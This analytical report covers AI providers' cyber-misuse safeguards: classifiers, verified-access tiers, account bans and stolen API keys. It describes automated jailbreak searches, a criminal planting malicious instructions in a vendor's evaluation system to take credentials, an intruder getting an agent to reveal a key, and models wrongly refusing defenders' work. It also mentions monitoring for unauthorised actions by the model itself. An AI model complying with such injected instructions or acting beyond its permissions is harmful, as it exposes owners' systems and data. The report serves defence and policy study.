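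OpenAI first used such classifiers with GPT-5.6 Sol and its sister model Terra. If the activations suggest that a harmful answer is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. If the check finds harm, the system blocks the rest of the answer. Otherwise, the text resumes. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to retrain these classifiers for each one. Anthropic also uses probes. Guru and colleagues report that the company expanded them after their study of banned accounts.

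Multiple safeguards help most when they fail on different requests. Suppose refusal training fails on 10% of malicious requests and the filters miss 5%. If the failures are independent, 0.5% of the requests get past both. If the model also complies with every request the filters miss, 5% get past both, and refusal training adds no protection beyond the filters. For this reason, OpenAI trains biology refusals separately from classifiers.

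Publishing a classifier can also weaken it. Astra's safety reasoner is similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI has released for anyone to download. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the research institute Mila, told Fortune (2025) that openly released classifiers can help attackers as well as defenders, because attackers can study them for weaknesses. Researchers can look for the same weaknesses and report them, and a flaw in the public model may not exist in the one that protects Astra.

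### What happens after a flag

When activity looks unsafe, OpenAI may block the output, send the prompt to a less capable model, or escalate the case for enforcement. Enforcement combines automated and human review and depends on how serious the activity is and whether the user has done it before.

OpenAI limited misuse of GPT-5.3-Codex mainly by sending traffic that its monitors flagged as suspicious to GPT-5.2, an older and less capable model, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. Developers could see in their logs which model had answered and report mistakes, and users who verified their identity could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex.

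Those checks applied to accounts, but OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. If a request-level check mistakenly flags one of a developer's 1,000 requests in a week, the other 999 go through normally, whereas an account-level restriction could also affect the hundreds of harmless requests that follow. But a check limited to the current request misses useful evidence from the user's earlier requests.

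By September, OpenAI was using both. Astra's filters can block a single response, and OpenAI applies the stricter refusal boundary and monitoring that covers more context to accounts it assesses as higher risk.

Sending a request to an older model is less disruptive for honest users than blocking it because they still get an answer, but so do attackers, and older models are no longer weak. Anthropic reroutes most cyber tasks from Claude Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8, which is newer than Opus 4.6, one of the models that solved every challenge in RAND's re-test. Stopping a malicious request then depends mostly on Opus 4.8's own refusals and filters. Rerouting mainly limits access to abilities that Opus 5.5 has and Opus 4.8 lacks.

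### A hundred malicious requests in a million

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the legitimate ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Legitimate | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |

Fewer than 2% of the filter's flags are correct, even though it wrongly flags only 0.5% of legitimate requests. This is known as the base-rate problem. When malicious requests are rare, even a small error rate on legitimate ones produces far more false alarms than correct flags. Catching every malicious request would hardly change the proportion. To make half of the flags correct, the provider would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.01%.

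The right response to a flag depends on the proportion of flags that are false. If each of these flags came from a different person, banning everyone flagged would remove about 50 innocent users for every malicious one, so briefly pausing an answer is much easier to justify than a ban.

A second check can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose a slower, more careful model reads only the roughly 5,100 flagged conversations, confirms 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly confirms 2% of the others. That leaves about 94 true alarms and 100 false ones. The provider misses five malicious conversations that the filter had caught, but nearly half of the remaining flags are correct, and the slower model reads only about one conversation in 200. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, because the careful model is more likely to misjudge conversations that the fast filter also misjudged.

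The same filter's flags are also far more reliable where malicious requests are common. If 50 of every 1,000 requests from a group of suspicious accounts were malicious, the filter would correctly flag about 50 requests and wrongly flag about five, so 91% of its flags would be right. This supports OpenAI's decision to apply stricter limits to higher-risk accounts, provided that it identifies those accounts correctly.

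False alarms also add up over long tasks. If an agent takes 300 steps and each has an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 78%. In practice, false alarms would cluster in certain kinds of work, so many long tasks would finish without any and some would be interrupted repeatedly. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks.

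OpenAI expected its restrictions for GPT-5.3-Codex to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no percentage. Even 0.1% would be 1,000 requests in a million, ten times the 100 malicious requests in the example.

### Fable, Mythos and a 99% block rate

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models show two ways to control a powerful model, by restricting who can use it and by blocking misuse. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reported in June that the Trump administration had effectively barred anyone who was not a US national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both models were back by 1 July. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak that had prompted the restrictions "in over 99% of cases".

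That is a high block rate for one known technique, but it is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks techniques that nobody had found when Anthropic built it. The rate also doesn't measure how often the classifier blocks legitimate requests.

With Mythos, Anthropic relies more on checking who the user is. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers security professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards adjusted to their work. It doesn't list Fable. Verified users still face limits, including a ban on extortion and on any request with a stated malicious intent. The model may also refuse permitted work, or a classifier may block it. Anthropic says it is trying to reduce both problems.

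Anthropic evidently considered its existing protections inadequate for its next model. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that on 30 November the company postponed the release to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said he might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Unauthorised hacking could mean attacks the model starts itself as well as attacks users ask for, so the delay may not be a judgement on the misuse filters.

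### What red teams found

Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. OpenAI measures these hours in equivalents of Nvidia's A100 chip, so the search would have taken a single A100 about 80 years. One part of the testing for Astra took an estimated 200,000 hours, not counting the computing used by the attacking models.

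Old jailbreaks and systematic variations on them did not enable Astra to produce working exploits on ExploitBench. But searches for new techniques found jailbreaks that got it to help with exploit development, and OpenAI added protections against them.

Four private companies then tested Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. They had better access than an ordinary attacker, because OpenAI told them which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. But the criteria were demanding. OpenAI considered both whether a jailbreak allowed behaviour its policies forbid and how much skill the model lost. A jailbreak that extracted only a few forbidden answers, or left the model unable to write an exploit, might not have qualified.

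This result is more reassuring if the testers were good. If a serious jailbreak existed and each company had an independent 50% chance of finding it, all four would miss it about 6% of the time. If each had a 20% chance, that would rise to 41%. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make them hard to find.

OpenAI also believes, based on retrospective tests, that the safeguards on its public products would have stopped its agents from compromising another company's systems in July. Such tests are useful, but developers who run them already know what the past attack looked like, and the next one may look different.

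The clearest outside figures on both wrongful answers and wrongful refusals come from biology. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tested whether Astra with its safeguards refused the requests it should and answered the rest.

| Model with safeguards | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% |

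Astra refused far more of the harmful requests, but it also refused 4.7% of the benign ones, up from 1%. The cyber safeguards might have a better or worse balance. The 4.7% error rate comes from a set of test questions and may not apply to ordinary use, where most conversations have nothing to do with viruses or break-ins. OpenAI's test of its misuse monitors has a similar limit because it deliberately includes borderline cases, so its error rates can't simply replace the invented 0.5% in the base-rate calculation.

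### Why a whole session matters more than one request

A user may ask an agent to list the accounts on a server, look for stored passwords and find out which other machines accept them. Both an administrator cleaning up after a leak and an intruder would have reason to ask for all of this. Later steps may be more revealing, for example if the agent starts sending the passwords to a computer outside the company. A filter that examines each step alone could allow every step before that one, and might allow that one too if it had no record that the data being sent was passwords.

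OpenAI assesses the risk of whole operations because a user can combine individually permissible steps into a harmful attack. Among the banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, the number of techniques an account used was also a poor guide to its risk. Anthropic is developing ways to detect how users have a model link its steps together, such as looking for long series of actions with no human involved, or for a model deciding by itself where to go next in a network.

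Weak evidence can become strong when a provider combines it. Suppose one user in about 10,000 is a thief, and a certain kind of step is ten times as common among thieves as among other users. Someone who takes one such step still has only about a 0.1% chance of being a thief, and a filter that assesses each step separately would never estimate a higher chance than that. If a user takes five different steps of this kind, and each is independent evidence, combining them raises the odds by a factor of 100,000 to about ten to one, or a 91% chance.

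Context also makes repeated attempts riskier for an attacker. If a filter has a 99% chance of blocking each attempt, independently of the others, the attacker will eventually get one through, but only after 99 blocks on average. If the provider restricts the account after ten blocks, the attacker's chance of success falls to just under 10%. The provider should also consider how much each person uses the model, because with a false-positive rate of 0.5%, an engineer who sends 2,000 requests a month would also collect about ten blocks.

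To connect the steps of an attack, a provider has to keep records of them, which some business customers do not want. Filters that follow a whole session also need time to detect misuse, and an agent that can copy a database in seconds may finish first. OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions by Astra itself runs alongside the agent's work and can pause a conversation, but OpenAI acknowledges that harm may occur before the pause.

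Even with a complete record, a provider could not always tell a thief from an honest user. The five-step calculation counts each step as separate evidence, but penetration testers routinely take all five, so more context would make the provider more suspicious of testers as well as thieves. A tester's session can match a thief's from reconnaissance to the copied password database, and the thief can paste in a forged letter of authorisation at the start.

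## Verified access for security professionals

OpenAI and Anthropic offer verified access, which relaxes a model's cyber restrictions for users who show who they are and what work they do. They use verification because a provider can require a government ID check before any work starts, and passing one under a false name is harder and riskier than pasting a forged letter into a chat.

### Defenders whom the filters stop

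Malware analysts take malicious programs apart, and incident responders investigate break-ins while the intruder may still be inside. Like penetration testers, they run into filters built to stop attackers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. In *The safety penalty*, a post on the blog of Cisco's security team Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that such restrictions slow defenders during an attack, while their adversaries work without any.

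OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Hugging Face's investigators tried to use Claude Opus and Fable to analyze the attack, but the models' safeguards wrongly classified the analysis as an attempt to build an exploit, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The company used open-weight models instead.

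Incident responders need approval in advance, because applying for an exemption during an attack is unlikely to help. The criminal Mandiant investigated compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours, and OpenAI sets no fixed time for reviewing applications.

### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, individuals could verify their identity and companies could request access for a team. Researchers who needed still more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only programme. OpenAI also promised $10 million in credits for its models, aimed at teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

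In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion of the program to "thousands" of verified individuals and "hundreds" of teams. Members willing to go through further checks could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security tasks.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how the access levels differed by May. Ordinary users could not get a demonstration exploit for a published flaw. Verified users could, but the model would not help them try it on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a limited group protecting critical infrastructure, would help write the exploit and try it on a live system. OpenAI had trained this preview model mainly to be more permissive, with little increase in skill.

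OpenAI released a more capable version of GPT-5.5-Cyber in June, at first to about 30 partners, according to CyberMaterial. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that OpenAI also began letting approved security vendors use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in their products. A small hospital that would never apply for access could therefore benefit through its security vendor.

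On 10 August, OpenAI replaced these levels with two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Blue removed the system-level filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model still refused nearly all of the most sensitive requests. Red gave access to models trained for security work. Researchers had complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing requests, and OpenAI found that it completed 57.3% of advanced requests, compared with 95.0% for the new GPT-5.6-Cyber.

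The tiers had changed again by the end of November, when OpenAI described them as follows:

| Tier | Who may apply | Models with fewer refusals | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | None | Reviewing and patching code, planning defences |
| Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches |
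| Red | Organisations only | The Blue models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and specialised Cyber models | Advanced security assessments, vulnerability research |

In August, OpenAI offered both tiers to approved individuals and organisations. Individuals can no longer apply for Red, although a few have access as an exception. An independent researcher can therefore get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but not from GPT-6.2 Astra, the faster of the two models that solved AISI's hardest range. OpenAI began restricting Astra's cyber abilities after rating it Critical.

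Approval takes effect only after an administrator enables Daybreak and the user switches it on for a request. An engineer's everyday work therefore stays under the ordinary filters, which reduces accidents. This does little to stop a malicious member, who can also switch Daybreak on.

### Who gets in, and what stays forbidden

An individual applicant must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and live in a region where OpenAI offers the programme. The identity-checking company Persona handles verification, which includes a government ID and signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

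Individuals must also log in with a hardware-backed passkey. A passkey is a cryptographic credential that replaces a password, and this kind stays on a physical security key that the user plugs in or taps. Users have no password to enter on a fake login page, and a thief can't copy the credential to another device. In May, OpenAI planned to require stronger account security from 1 June for individuals using its most permissive models. In August, it announced that all individual accounts would need hardware keys from 1 September, and it later gave existing members until 1 October. Organisations follow a separate process. Under the May rules, they could instead confirm that their login system resisted phishing.

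OpenAI may ask organisations about their security skills, the work they plan to do and the accounts they will use. It also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A large software company can meet this test far more easily than a two-person consultancy, which is hard to reconcile with the "clear, objective criteria" OpenAI promised in April. Rejected applicants can't find out which check they failed, and support staff can't overturn the decision. OpenAI did not say in its April, May and August announcements how many applicants it turned down.

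Approved users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell their access or use it to serve customers. Under the May rules, safeguards would still block credential theft, hiding from defenders and attacks on third parties. But in one of OpenAI's August examples, GPT-5.6-Cyber helps with a tool that extracts saved login data, a request Sol refuses even under Blue. A penetration tester may need such a tool to show a client what a thief could take. At the highest tier, then, whether using the tool counts as theft depends on the client's permission.

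Access to OpenAI's newest model has more conditions. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced the model on 5 November. The company trained it to stay within the scope a researcher sets. UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating* reports that a limited group of Red customers got it first and that OpenAI planned to give the rest access over the following weeks. Each organisation needs separate approval. OpenAI also announced $1 billion to support members who protect infrastructure such as power grids and water systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. OpenAI's *Daybreak* shows that this support is in credits that recipients can spend only on OpenAI's own service.

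### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April and chose its first members itself. It gave Claude Mythos Preview to launch partners and more than 40 other organisations, but did not release the model to the public. Anthropic reasoned that other developers, possibly including some less committed to safety, would soon have models with similar abilities, so the organisations behind important software needed time to fix it first. Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reports that Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in sectors including power, water, healthcare and communications.

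Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which security professionals can apply to join, more closely resembles Daybreak. Both companies therefore have a wider programme for ordinary security work and a narrower one for their strongest models.

Some Chinese developers instead reduce a model's offensive abilities for everyone. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot did this with recent models, while Alibaba stopped publishing the full parameters of its latest flagship. Weaker models need no identity checks, but honest penetration testers can't apply to regain the missing abilities.

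### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The clearest evidence of benefit comes from government agencies. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI models to help find six vulnerabilities in the software that runs MikroTik's network devices. The team tested the findings on real systems and, after MikroTik released fixes, confirmed that they stopped attacks it had already observed. ENISA, the EU's cyber agency, found four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and fixes for all four are public.

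ENISA and CERT-EU's review of 27 software projects also suggests that most of the issues the models report are not false alarms. Software maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible issues they assessed. That figure doesn't cover issues they didn't assess, and the review used models from more than one developer, so the result can't be attributed to Daybreak alone.

OpenAI's own searches found many more flaws. UA.News reports that its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to help build exploits for 948 flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system, 588 of which were new. The Vanguard USA reports that the Linux work cost $1.2 million, or roughly $1,270 per flaw. These results are good evidence that the model is useful, but weaker evidence for verified access, because OpenAI's staff could use the model without joining Daybreak.

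Reports conflict on whether developers patched all of the flaws. The Vanguard USA, citing the news site CyberScoop, says they did. UA.News says only that Mozilla had begun issuing fixes for Firefox, and that OpenAI had sent Linux developers details of 304 critical findings with proposed fixes.

The gap between finding and fixing is easier to measure for Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Anthropic had passed 1,596 of these to 281 open-source projects, and only 97 (6%) had a confirmed fix, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. The count came only six weeks after the launch and excludes partners' fixes to their own products. Anthropic said that checking, reporting and patching flaws had become the bottleneck.

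*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, from Schneier on Security, calls the low number of patches "weird" and objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding details. After five months, the security company VulnCheck compared Anthropic's public list of findings with other records and found many discrepancies. Anthropic had updated the list only twice, so the dates on it don't show when people learned of a flaw. VulnCheck still considers AI tools very useful for finding vulnerabilities.

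None of these projects had a comparison group of similar defenders using an ordinary model. Some flaws would probably have been found anyway, so the totals overstate what special access added.

### What access costs defenders

Individual members can lose access through no fault of their own. OpenAI admitted that it had removed some Blue accounts because of a technical error in its verification process. It apologised, but those members had to apply again with no guarantee of approval. Foreign defenders also face a political risk, since the US government effectively barred non-Americans from Anthropic's Mythos 5 for a time in June.

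From 20 November, individuals could no longer use Blue through OpenAI's programming interface, which researchers need to build the model into their own tools. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that individuals could still use Blue in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, or move to a business account.

The sharpest dispute over privacy began in late October, when OpenAI told members that from 29 November it would train its models on Blue sessions from personal accounts, even if the user had switched training off. These sessions can contain a client's code or unfixed flaws. KIberblick's *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen* (2026) notes that the account security OpenAI requires of individuals had switched training off automatically, and that OpenAI offered an opt-out only after criticism. Business customers were exempt from the start.

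OpenAI said it would use the sessions to improve its safeguards against misuse. Records of honest security work would help it build filters that don't flag such work as crime. But the same records could expose clients who never agreed to share them.

Privacy and oversight also conflict when a customer wants OpenAI to keep no data. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit permissive models for these customers, because it would be less likely to notice abuse. A company with a legal duty to keep its clients' data confidential may therefore find it harder to get these models.

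### Thousands of members or a few hundred

OpenAI argues for broad access, writing in April that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". On this view, attackers will get capable models anyway, so every legitimate defender kept out is one more easy target. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers say Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without guardrails.

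Admitting more people to a verified access program raises the chance of admitting a thief. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 applicants, 50 are thieves and 950 are defenders. A light check that rejects 90% of the thieves and 20% of the defenders admits five thieves and 760 defenders. A strict check that rejects 98% of the thieves and 60% of the defenders admits one thief and 380 defenders. The strict check therefore turns away 95 more defenders for each additional thief it keeps out. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage one thief could do with the model, so a provider can reasonably use the light check for malware analysis and the strict one for building exploits.

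Anthropic's reasoning at the launch of Glasswing supports giving access to a small group first. If a model can find thousands of serious flaws, the companies that maintain the software should be able to fix them before many others can look for them. A few maintainers can also protect everyone who uses their products, including people who would never apply for access.

Early access for defenders works only if maintainers fix flaws faster than similar models spread. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released the open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after Glasswing began. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that, in Anthropic's own tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, while Mythos Preview built 56. Chance could easily explain a gap that small. One benchmark doesn't show that the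 models are equal, but this result suggests that Glasswing members' head start lasted only months. Early in that period, only 6% of the flaws reported to open-source projects had a confirmed fix.

A group can also be less exclusive than it looks. If each of 200 organisations gave 50 employees access, 10,000 people could use the model, and the provider would rely on each employer to choose those employees well.

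In practice, the two companies' approaches have become more similar. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to a few organisations first, and in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic now describes its role as safely providing wide access. They now disagree mostly about how long individuals and small firms should have to wait. Access through security vendors helps small firms that need protection, but not independent researchers who want to look for flaws themselves.

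### What an identity check cannot establish

An ID check links an account to a real person but doesn't show what that person wants the model for. Spies and disgruntled employees can have genuine passports and convincing job titles. Verification may still deter some people, because the provider could give their names to the police.

An identity check also cannot establish what a member will do months later, when a client's permission to test its systems may have expired. OpenAI asks members for legal assurances and monitors their use, but a contract between two other companies may not appear in the conversation. A member who tests the wrong company by mistake could look the same as one who does it on purpose.

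The person using a verified account may also not be the one who passed the check. These accounts are worth stealing, especially since criminals already trade in access to AI models. A hardware key protects the login but does not by itself stop a thief from copying the session token afterwards or taking over a computer that is already logged in. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI therefore also requires organisations that use the API to list the network addresses their requests will come from. This makes a stolen API key much less useful elsewhere, though an intruder inside the organisation's network could still send requests from an approved address.

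## Account bans, stolen access and downloadable models

A provider that catches a customer stealing passwords can close the account, even if the customer passed an identity check. Filters have to judge a request in seconds, but investigators can spend days on a case, compare it with other accounts and look at what happened outside the conversation. Closing an attacker's account doesn't help if the attacker has stolen somebody else's access or runs a model on their own machine.

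### From a signal to a ban

An investigation may start with an automated signal or a tip. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes On Wagner, an investigative project. The company removed the account, then used the operation's behaviour to build automated detections for similar activity.

Investigators also have to work out which other accounts belong to the same people, since closing one of twenty accounts does little to stop them. Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors* describes Russian-speaking attackers who used each account for a single session and made small improvements to their Windows malware. One such session can look like ordinary debugging, but investigators who compare the sessions can see that someone is building malware.

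Evidence that connects accounts often comes from outside the provider. OpenAI (2025) banned a group of accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing and matched publicly reported Chinese espionage groups. In at least one case, an account's registration email address had reportedly also sent phishing messages. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) tied accounts that were developing credential stealers to Russian-speaking criminals, who had posted evidence of the work in a Telegram channel for such groups.

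The evidence linking a new operation to an earlier one is sometimes weaker. OpenAI's June 2026 threat report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, covers propaganda rather than hacking, but it includes an example. One social media account from the new operation had posted images also used by an operation exposed in 2025. OpenAI judged this insufficient to prove a connection between the two operations, though it added to the impression of linked activity on X in support of Chinese influence efforts.

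The people behind both operations in the June report used VPNs, which route many customers' traffic through the same network addresses. Banning everyone who shared an address with them would therefore remove innocent users too.

Investigators also have to decide when to ban an account. An immediate ban protects the next victim but warns the attackers, who may abandon their other accounts before investigators link them to the group. Waiting lets investigators identify more of the group, but the attacks continue. When intruders can take over a victim's cloud in three hours, even a short wait can let another attack succeed.

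### Warning victims and telling others

Thieves banned from Claude still have the passwords they stole with it, and those keep working until the victims change them. After banning the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, Anthropic therefore contacted victims, government authorities and industry partners. It doesn't say how many victims it reached or how quickly they cancelled their stolen credentials. Those figures would be a better measure of the harm prevented than the number of accounts closed.

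Providers can also warn software makers. When Google Threat Intelligence Group found the criminals' program for bypassing two-factor authentication, it worked with the maker of the affected software to disclose the flaw. Once users install a fix, the program stops working for all attackers, including those who have never used a Google model.

Providers share what they learn because each sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks of all kinds that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. OpenAI bans the accounts and, where appropriate, shares its findings with partners, who might recognise a server address or a piece of malware that OpenAI does not. Sharing is harder when the evidence is in private conversations, because a company that passes on too much may expose innocent customers it linked to a case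 by mistake.

### How long misuse lasts, and who comes back

Neither Anthropic's September hacking cases nor OpenAI's June report gives the time from an attacker's first misuse to the ban. Anthropic does report that one activist's campaign ran for a month and that attackers linked to ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks. These durations are a poor guide to the usual delay, because an attacker whom Anthropic bans on the first day rarely makes a notable case study.

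The speed of a ban matters even after the first attack. The extortionist GTG-2002 may have affected 17 organisations in a month. If the attacks were evenly spaced, a ban after one week would have come before about 13 of them. It would have prevented those attacks only if the criminal could not carry on with another account or model.

Some banned actors return. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes "recidivism" by a propaganda operation of probable Russian origin. Google has found attackers who register accounts automatically and move from one to the next, often exploiting free trials. It also examined PROMPTSPY, Android malware whose operators could send it a new key for Google's Gemini model if the old one stopped working. Google disabled the assets behind it.

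These examples don't show the rate at which banned attackers return. That rate matters because an attacker who works for *d* days before each ban and needs *r* days to resume is active for a share *d* / (*d* + *r*) of the time.

| Invented example | Days before ban | Days to return | Share of time active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow ban, easy return | 20 | 2 | 91% |
| Fast ban, easy return | 2 | 2 | 50% |
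| Fast ban, hard return | 2 | 10 | 17% |

A provider that takes three weeks to notice misuse gains little from making it harder for banned attackers to return. Raising *r* from two days to ten in the first row would still leave the attacker active two thirds of the time. Providers could publish the median time to a ban and the share of banned actors they see again within, say, 90 days. The second figure would be a minimum, because a provider can count only the returning actors it recognises.

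### Free computing and someone else's name

When a program uses an API key, the provider bills the key's owner and records the activity under the owner's name. According to Anthropic, a thief can therefore sell a stolen key, get computing at the owner's expense, and hide behind the owner's identity.

Using a stolen key weakens several safeguards at once. The provider may have checked the owner's identity and seen a year of harmless work, so the account looks low-risk. If the provider bans the account, an innocent company loses its service and the attacker switches to another stolen key. Cancelling the key and telling the owner is usually better, but the provider first has to recognise that two different people are using it. The thief still faces any filters that apply to the owner.

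GTG-50029, the French-speaking activist who got into at least 14 organisations, used stolen keys for the whole month-long campaign. The activist's software found keys that companies had left exposed, checked that they worked and switched between them, so that the requests mixed with the owners' normal traffic. The activist took about 140,000 records from one political campaign platform, including people's political opinions. The activist also combined stolen data with older leaks in a dark web service where anyone could search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement.

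Anthropic attributes all of this to one person. Without stolen keys, that person would have had to pay for a month of heavy use and leave a payment trail, or keep opening new accounts.

### GTG-50020 and the unreleased model

A stolen key normally gives access only to the models its owner can use. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial technology companies, sought wider access by planting malicious instructions in a system that an AI vendor used for automated evaluations. This exposed the system's credentials, which included the vendor's working keys for several AI providers. The criminal began using those keys to attack both that vendor and unrelated targets.

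GTG-50020 then used the same method to attack roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, trying to gain access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic says that GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen routes, all of which failed, and that Anthropic's own systems were never compromised.

The case is good evidence that at least one criminal thought a better model was worth considerable effort. It is weaker evidence that unreleased models are safe from theft, because Anthropic's count covers only one criminal's attempts, and the outside companies that test or resell its models also have to protect their access.

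### Resellers, honest and otherwise

Okta, which sells login systems, reports in *Inside the underground market for AI access* that stolen access sells for 70% to 90% less than a normal subscription. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* describes resellers who don't break into anything, but collect sign-up bonuses and credits meant for start-ups and sell the access.

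Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports Google's September findings that the numbers of buyers and sellers of AI accounts grew during 2026 and that the average advertised price more than doubled. More sellers would normally push the price down, so demand probably grew faster than supply. Sellers may also have begun to offer more expensive kinds of account, and buyers don't always pay the advertised price.

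GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, sold what it called cheap access to Claude but sent customers' requests to a different model. The software that customers installed also stole their Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers.

In a similar scheme that Anthropic describes, the malicious software stayed on victims' devices. If a victim reset a stolen account, the software sent the new session to the thief too, so a reset works only after someone has removed the software from the device.

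### The key METR did not miss

In March 2026, an intruder stole a key that the research non-profit METR used to access a developer's public models, and METR did not notice for about three weeks. METR (2026) explains that a researcher was running AI agents through an app on a personal cloud server, behind a login page. The researcher had built the app largely with AI, and a flaw in it silently disabled the login for several days. The intruder found the app, got an agent to reveal the key, and gained lasting access to the server.

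The thief used credits worth about $600,000, or nearly $1,200 an hour over three weeks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for solving AISI's hardest range was $168, so the same sum would pay for about 3,500 such runs. METR doesn't say what the thief used the credits for, and reselling them is as plausible as hacking.

METR tests AI models, so very heavy usage and strange error messages were normal there. The developer had provided the credits for free, so METR received no bill that might have alerted it, and it could not set a spending limit on the key. Its usage dashboard also did not show every user when requests were hitting the developer's limits.

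A small customer would have had a better chance of noticing. KPMG describes a three-person development team in Mexico that normally paid Google Cloud $180 a month, until someone used its stolen key to run up more than $82,000 in charges in 48 hours. An alert set at ten times the team's usual daily spending would have gone off within minutes, provided the billing data were up to date. At METR, an alert that sensitive would have gone off during ordinary work, so attackers who want to stay hidden have reason to look for heavy users.

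The researcher had no access to unreleased models or confidential data, so the key could not be used to reach them, which limited the damage. That separation mattered again in May, when attackers made heavy use of agents to probe METR's public systems. They may have wanted access to the most advanced models. At the time, a flaw in one public service exposed some unpublished evaluation data, including sensitive-model data that METR had put there by mistake. The attackers had tried that service in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw. An independent researcher found and reported it.

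### Making a stolen key worth less

Owners can limit what a thief gets from a key by restricting its spending, permissions and lifetime. METR has since added spending alerts where it can, shortened the life of its credentials and tightened its rules on keeping keys on personal servers. NIST, the American standards agency, recommends that AI agents use credentials that are issued when needed, work only for the intended recipient and expire when the job is done. It warns that an ordinary long-lived key doesn't prove who is presenting it.

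At the METR thief's average rate, a key that expired after an hour would have limited the loss to about $1,200 instead of $600,000, if the thief had copied only the key. But METR's intruder could still get into the server and might have collected each new key as it arrived. Short-lived keys are therefore a strong defence when a key is left in public code, but much weaker when an intruder has access to the machine.

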